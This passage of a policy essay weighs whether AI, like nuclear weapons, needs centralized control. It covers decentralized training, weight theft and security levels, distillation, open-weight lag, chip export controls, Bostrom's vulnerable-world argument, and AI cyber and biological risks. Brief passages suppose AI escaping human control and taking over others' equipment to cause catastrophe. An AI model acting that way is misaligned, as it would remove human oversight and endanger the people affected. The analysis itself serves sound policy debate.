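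Participants also need a reason to lend their machines. The Pluralis run drew 612 applicants, counted by internet address, and 404 of them never got in. But that run needed only about 60 outside machines at a time, whereas a frontier run would need tens of thousands of expensive chips for months. Covenant rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. Paying people this way works only while others are willing to buy the currency, and the finished model brings in little money to support the currency's price, because Covenant published the weights for anyone to use.

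Somebody also has to run the training. Covenant's developers changed the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and again when progress stalled. All the machines have to follow the same schedule, like the workers in Engels's cotton mill, though in principle the machines' owners could vote on it.

In practice, the organizers have kept much of the control. Pluralis admitted contributors through a single gatekeeper, which assigned them to stages and could exclude them by not renewing their credentials. Only the company's own machines held the first and last stages or did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized", although they want later versions to do without a central organizer. Pluralis could also have assembled the whole model in this run, because it had machines in every stage and stored regular copies, even though Avraham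 and colleagues describe a system in which no single party ever has all the weights.

Bittensor's openness has also been disputed. Covenant left the network in April 2026, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor of "decentralization theater". He alleged that one of Bittensor's founders had far more power than the public believed and had used it to cut off payments to Covenant's projects. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report on the split, found no independent confirmation of his allegations.

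Dividing up the training does not settle who controls the finished model. When the organizers publish the weights, as Covenant did, the contributors have no more say over its use than anyone else who downloads it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes an alternative in which participants train and run a model together without any of them holding all the weights. They could then charge for its use, share the income and refuse some requests, which would combine restricted access with dispersed ownership. But they would need a way to make those decisions. Voting in proportion to hardware would favor whoever owns the most chips, and if each account had one vote, people could gain influence by opening more accounts.

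## Keeping finished models in few hands

Making ten atomic bombs takes about ten times as much plutonium as making one, and each bomb uses up its explosive when it goes off. But anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and running a copy doesn't wear it out. A model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 525 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send the larger file in less than five hours and the smaller one in 70 minutes.

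Model weights are harder to guard than nuclear warheads. Missing plutonium shows up in an inventory, and the owner may get it back, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and seizing one copy does nothing about the others. A state can also leave a warhead in a bunker for years, while a commercial model earns money only when its weights are running on computers that customers can reach. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, did find that the large size of frontier models helps defenders by making an unauthorized transfer easier to notice or block.

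Guarding a model's weights is also not enough, because its abilities can spread without theft. Its developer may publish the weights, or a rival may build a similar model, with or without using the first model's answers.

### Published weights and how far they lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer gives up these options by publishing the weights. Users can then strip out safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. They also benefit, since they can adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue.

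AI developers don't have to publish their models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of one model, gpt-oss-120b, and two days later launched the stronger GPT-5 without releasing its weights. A government could forbid publication, but only by developers under its jurisdiction. The GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, which are among the strongest with open weights, all come from China. The United States has not forbidden its own developers to publish, either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones.

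How much a closed developer can keep to itself therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

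This test is lenient toward open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. On average, open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

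Epoch AI thinks even these figures may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically minded novice to work for someone with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The researchers also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a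 closed model almost seven months older. This result is weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes two later results. The table puts them next to the others.

| What the researchers tested | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
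|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a network (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks combined (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Decoder reported that another group, Lyptus Research, put the lag on cyber tasks at 5.7 months. Most estimates fall between four and seven months, but the methods differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States with a bomb, and its success did not give other countries one, whereas published weights are available to everyone at once.

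The security writer Tom Uren was somewhat early when he argued in June 2026 that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with unusually strong cyber skills (Uren 2026). CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. While open models lag, restricted access gives defenders time to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A few months may be enough for a browser company to do that, though probably not for a hospital with old equipment.

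### Rediscovery and distillation

A rival without access to a model's weights can still build a similar model, usually with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 is a better model than the original GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a sixth as many operations.

Part of this saving comes from better methods, which are hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, whereas weights sit in one file. Someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Bomb designers relied on skills that took years of practice to learn, so AI developers may be worse placed to keep a lead through secrecy. To protect such ideas from the most capable states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could need isolated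 sites, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. These measures would be a lot like those at wartime Los Alamos, and they would slow research because colleagues could no longer talk freely. They also wouldn't stop a competitor from having the same idea independently.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next token i, and the student assigns its own probability qᵢ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

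−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text it writes, not the full set of probabilities. The student's developer can still collect many answers and train on those, as if they were ordinary text.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can take surprisingly few of them. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took an Alibaba model with about 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 47 to about 60 percent, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The model probably learned to reason at length with what it already knew, since 1,000 solutions can hardly have taught it much new science. Distillation of this kind would therefore help most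 when the model being trained is already good.

Developers have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the accusations are true, they don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation rather than their developers' own work.

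A company can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer can ask, closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. But a rival's questions can look much like those of an ordinary heavy user. A developer could exclude rivals more reliably by serving only a few customers it knows well, but it would lose most of its income. Governments with nuclear weapons never faced this trade-off because they had no customers for them.

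### Theft of weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, among others, and defined five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
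| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The lower levels are mostly good practice for any large company, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. From SL3 on, a company must also guard against its own staff by giving few people access to the weights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. SL5 requires eight independent layers of protection and storing the weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model.

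In 2024 RAND thought no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer.

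Developers say little about which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker said this information is not public and could only estimate it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it didn't claim to be safe from the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security matching SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. That recommendation is weaker evidence of the company's actual security than an outside inspection would be, and outsiders have little chance to check either company.

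The top level remains a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centers, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach it. Security has already failed at much lower levels. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared them with selected researchers, and in January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

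If frontier weights need SL5 security, they will have to be held by something close to the kind of organization Winner described, with strict discipline, secrecy and probably close ties to the state. That requirement would still only concern how each organization is run internally, and several organizations could meet it.

### The equipment needed to run a model

Anyone who gets the weights, legally or not, still needs a computer that can run them. The main obstacle is memory. The chips have to read the weights repeatedly while generating an answer, so a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips.

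In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top gaming card match the best models of any size after 6 to 12 months. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500. It can run a model with about 40 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. Epoch measured the lag between the trend line for the best small models and the one for the best models overall. It was about six or seven months on three measures and a little over twelve on the fourth, which is based on users' preferences. For example, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

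The real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. Models that reason at length also need more memory for the text they are working on. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same card has room for only about 25 billion weights.

The largest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. Running the 4-bit version of the 1.05-trillion-weight model at home would take at least 17 cards, which would cost more than $40,000 without the rest of the machine. The model can run from slower memory, but its answers then take much longer. Most people would pay a hosting company instead. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one of its simulated network attacks, with up to 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used as a baseline. However, a hosting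 company can see who its customers are and close their accounts.

A firm can run the model on its own servers instead of using a hosting company. A server with eight data-center chips of 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 4-bit version with some room to spare. The 16-bit version needs four such servers. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a university, a mid-sized company or a successful criminal group can afford.

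A state can easily run one copy of a model but is limited in how many it can run at once. Ten thousand such servers, each drawing about 10 kilowatts, would use 100 megawatts before cooling, roughly a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI data center. A government would need equipment on that scale to have AI do the work of a large part of its civil service or search all its rivals' software for weaknesses. A single stolen bomb can destroy a city, but what someone can do with a stolen model depends partly on how many chips they have. This is the best reason to try to control chips instead of weights.

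### Whether chips are AI's uranium

In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute with uranium. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily, whereas chips are physical objects. They think four properties make compute a good target for government action. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to sell chips. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating several essential steps.

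Detection works best for the largest projects. Nobody can hide a data center that uses as much power as a city, and the owners usually advertise it. But the Covenant run, with at most 20 contributors at a time and eight chips each, would not have used enough electricity to stand out, and neither would one server running a stolen model. Chips are also harder to trace than nuclear material, since they give off no radiation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. If 140,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 ran together for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they could carry out about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as Epoch AI estimates were used to train xAI's Grok 4. But the smugglers sold to many buyers, few of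 whom could have assembled a cluster of that size.

A chip seller can refuse a buyer, but usually has no way to switch off a chip after selling it. A bomb or a reactor uses up its fuel, whereas a chip can train one model and then run others for years. A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. Sastry and colleagues discuss possible remedies, including an international chip registry and hardware that can be disabled remotely. They disagree among themselves about which would be desirable, and warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

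Compute is easy to count, but it is becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, whereas they don't change the amount of plutonium in a bomb of a given design. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, little more than a quarter of what GPT-4 took. Yet it scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. It also scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out only half a year earlier and took perhaps 86 times as much compute. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may owe some of its score to distillation or to tuning for the tests. Still, a fixed limit on compute soon misses models it was meant to catch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.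 Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro is just below that threshold, at 9.7 × 10²⁴, although AISI found the model about as good at short cyber tasks as a frontier model released five months earlier.

A count of training operations also leaves out what people spend on running a model. Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, measuring their difficulty by the time a human would need. When the researchers let the model use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reported. A model's capability therefore depends partly on its user's budget. This weakens limits on training, but it makes control over chips more useful, because anyone who wants to use a model heavily has to keep paying for compute. That compute is scarce, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens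 seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

The concentrated chip supply chain is the closest parallel to nuclear material, since few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as few organizations can enrich uranium. Three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Controls on this supply chain can work only while the governments that host the suppliers cooperate, and they give every excluded country a reason to build its own factories. Several countries took a decade or two to develop their own enrichment. Advanced chips may take longer, because a state needs enough of them to compete, whereas a handful of bombs can deter an attack.

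The comparison with uranium thus holds for training frontier models and running them on a huge scale, but not for a person or firm running one existing model. Even where it holds, it doesn't imply that there must be a single owner. Sastry and colleagues discuss, among other options, requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, much as two officers must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile.

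### Export controls on chips

The United States has used its position in the supply chain mainly against China. In October 2022 it barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, which stayed just within the limits. A year later the government tightened the rules to cover the H800, but DeepSeek already had enough of them to train V3, which used about 2,000. Because the original limits applied to one feature of a chip, Nvidia could design around them, and its buyers had a reason to write software that made up for the slower connections.

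American policy then became less predictable. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May before they took effect. It also blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April and allowed it again that summer. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export the H200 case by case, but it still presumed it would refuse applications for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's government has urged companies to buy domestic chips, partly so that they don't depend on Washington's decisions.

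These controls are meant to keep China from training and running AI on the largest scale, and they have probably raised its costs. It is hard to say by how much, since nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. They have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite the controls, trailing by four to seven months, but the lag might have been shorter without them. Refusing to sell China new chips does not disable the ones it already has, and many of the open-weight models that people elsewhere now run on their own machines were trained in China.

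## Whether the danger of misuse and accident requires central control

Winner based his claim about the chain of command on the bomb's "lethal properties", not on its price. The same argument for AI would be that a sufficiently dangerous model needs strict control even if many people could afford to run it. The harm could come from deliberate misuse or from an accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed a fuller version of this argument for dangerous inventions in general.

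### Easy nukes

Atomic bombs are rare mainly because fissile material is hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom expected secrecy to fail. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to tell many colleagues why they should stop publishing, and the explanation would have spread the idea. If a government had closed its physics departments, the physicists it dismissed would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. The authorities could have seized glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom thought that after the loss of several cities, governments would have paid informants, searched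 homes and perhaps executed people on the spot for owning the materials. He called this the optimistic scenario because the alternative was a collapse of law and order.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

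- states cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

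Whether a technology is this dangerous depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm one use does. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one small atomic bomb, terrorism would become much worse, but Bostrom thought most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, he thought civilization would probably end within a few years. By this standard, an AI model would be like an easy nuke if ordinary users could use it to cause mass deaths, either directly or by learning from it the skills they lacked.

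### Policing everyone

Bostrom considered milder remedies and found none that would work in general. Censorship doesn't stop other people from making the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive.

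That left two remedies. The first is preventive policing so thorough that a state can stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom's illustration was a "freedom tag" that everybody would have to wear around the neck. It would send video and sound to computers that look for suspicious behavior, and officers would watch whatever the computers flagged. He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to bind every state, because a worldwide pandemic could start in a single country that refused to police its people. He added that states might have to build such a system in advance, since a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to react.

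Bostrom's argument goes much further than Winner's. Winner's chain of command covers the people who handle the bomb, but Bostrom's police would have to watch the whole population, because anyone could have the technology. If Bostrom's hypothesis is true and AI is this kind of technology, then AI imposes the external requirement that nuclear weapons do not.

Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, and he did not judge whether the benefits of surveillance and world government would outweigh their dangers. He also recommended narrower measures against particular threats, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on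 governance.

### The arithmetic of many holders

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose N people or organizations hold a dangerous technology, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

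1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table uses p = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. In the last column, other people's defenses stop 99 of every 100 attempts or accidents before they become catastrophes.

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Chance in one year with strong defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1.0% |

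Five holders are therefore much safer than a thousand, but over fifty years the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe is still 22 percent. The value of p is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any AI model. If p is small enough, the number of holders hardly matters, since a thousand holders who each have one chance in a billion together present a risk of about one in a million.

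Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. He also expected one attack to encourage others, so a calculation that assumes each person acts independently would understate the risk.

Well-meaning people can cause the same problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a group of researchers who publish a model with biological skills because they expect it to save lives. If several groups could publish such a model, the least cautious one decides for everybody, and nobody can reverse the decision. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that their model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The paper recommends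 restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause.

### What the formula leaves out

In practice, the probability of misuse or accident varies between holders such as an army, a hospital and a man who wants revenge on his city. If a few reckless or malicious people account for most of the risk, screening people before they get access could remove much of it and still leave a thousand holders. This is a reason to restrict access, but it doesn't show that the technology should have few owners.

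The formula also leaves out defense, and the last column of the table treats it as fixed, but its strength may depend on who has the technology. If only five companies can use the best model for finding security flaws, everyone else has to defend their computers without it. This is the main argument for wide access. But if p is the same for every holder, a thousand holders are as safe as five only if the share of attempts that get past the defenses is 200 times smaller. The number of holders may not stay at five, however. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones by several months, so a restriction mostly delays the day when a thousand people have the same ability, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

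Holders also may not fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models and infrastructure. In the extreme case, where all holders fail together or not at all, the chance of a failure is p however many holders there are, but any failure affects all of them. Central control makes this kind of failure more likely if it leaves society with only a few models. Open weights don't necessarily prevent it, because thousands of organizations may download the same model.

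The formula counts catastrophes regardless of size, and a single dominant holder could do much more harm than one of many. Suppose each of 1,000 holders has a yearly chance of 0.001 of destroying one city. On average they destroy one city a year. If a single holder has the same chance of doing a thousand times as much damage, the average loss is the same. Restricting a technology to one owner therefore reduces the expected harm only if that owner is more careful or if concentration doesn't add much to the owner's power. Bostrom himself acknowledged that a world government would be a single point of failure because a bad regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

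### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting access to powerful AI. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many actors can get it, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open-weight models. They want governments to build resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning.

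One of their reasons is that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so governments would need harsher and harsher measures to keep the number of holders small. A society that relied on those measures would also be badly prepared when they failed. If someone stole the weights of a restricted model, or found a much cheaper way to train one, hospitals and power companies would face new attacks without having improved their defenses.

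Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can't make a model that is useful but impossible to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Filters, browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. This argument lends some support to Winner's first premise, that the danger is a fixed property of the technology. If nobody can remove the danger from the model, the dispute is about whether other defenses can substitute for central control.

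They conceded that if AI became so capable that it might escape human control, concentrating it in a few hands could be the right response, and wide access could be disastrous. But they considered such AI speculative. For now, they recommended cautiously promoting competition and open models while staying ready to change course. They therefore disagree with Bostrom partly about what AI is likely to become.

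In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that states could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because bombs depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Scarce chips come close to one, though, for training the most advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that control would tend to grow. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then perhaps customers' access to closed ones.

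Their example of a restriction that went wrong is encryption. The American government tried to limit exports of encryption software and wanted access to private communications, because criminals could use encryption to hide. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

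The two admit that resilience is hard to put into practice. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government has done little of this work. Restricting a few companies is quicker. If the realistic alternative to restricting a model is no preparation, the case for restricting it is stronger than a comparison with well-funded resilience suggests.

### Technology that favors defense

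Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different way to avoid Bostrom's choice. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggested speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include better indoor air, cheap breath tests for viruses, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. In the calculation above, such tools reduce the harm each holder can do, so the number of holders matters less.

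Buterin accepted part of Bostrom's argument. He wrote that where attack is easier than defense, spreading a technology widely leads to a constant risk of catastrophe, or to rule by someone who offers protection and never gives up power. But he thought central authorities are often the source of the risk. He noted that major governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic. The origin of the virus remains disputed. He also thought armed forces were the most likely source of an AI disaster, and that governments would exempt their militaries from any safety rules.

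He preferred legal liability to licenses, and would hold the people who use AI liable first, since they decide what it does. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure their computers before an attack.

If that were not enough, he would support a way to shut down 90 to 99 percent of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not favor one country or company.

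This would be a powerful form of central control, proposed by someone who distrusts central control. But it divides authority, as the two keys of a missile crew do, and it lets the bodies stop the chips but not choose what runs on them. A similar mechanism could be used in an emergency without one organization owning the models, provided manufacturers everywhere built it into their chips.

### Cyberattacks

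AI models have become much better at attacking computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

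Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Both newer models also completed a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenses. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

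The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the institute sees these skills increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. Developers therefore can't easily leave them out of a model that writes software well.

The same skills are useful for defense. A programmer can search a product for flaws before releasing it, and one correction can protect everyone who installs it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that find flaws automatically have worked for years on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools of defense. For a time, though, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be at real risk from AI.

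For cyberattacks, the argument for wide access is stronger in the long run, because defenders can use AI to remove the flaws that attackers need. But during the first few months, a model can find flaws faster than their owners can correct them, so the argument for restriction is stronger then.

### Biological weapons

Defenders have fewer advantages against an engineered disease. A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to make new pathogens. If AI gave many more people the same skills, more of them could launch an attack, and a single attack could spread around the world.

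Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore concentrate on screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. These measures also work against people who don't use AI.

The best test so far of whether AI gives beginners the practical skill is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

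The people with AI did slightly better on most of the tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though this difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

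The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice, and about the stronger models released since.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in computing, because one successful attack could kill millions and wide access helps defenders less. But instead of restricting AI models, a government can require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, which leaves people free to use AI for other purposes. Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that small DNA synthesis machines could let people avoid the suppliers' checks. If such machines became common, and models could supply the skill that attackers lack, there would be much more reason to restrict the models too.

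### Restricted releases

AI companies have begun to restrict their most dangerous products without waiting for a law. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to selected companies and to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

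OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began to release Astra to customers, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

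In both cases a private company gave access to its model only to users it trusted, and no state had to run the model or decide who could use it. This is evidence that one form of central control is practical without the others. Restricting access is also a reasonable answer to the cyber danger in the short run, since the trusted users can improve software that millions of other people depend on.

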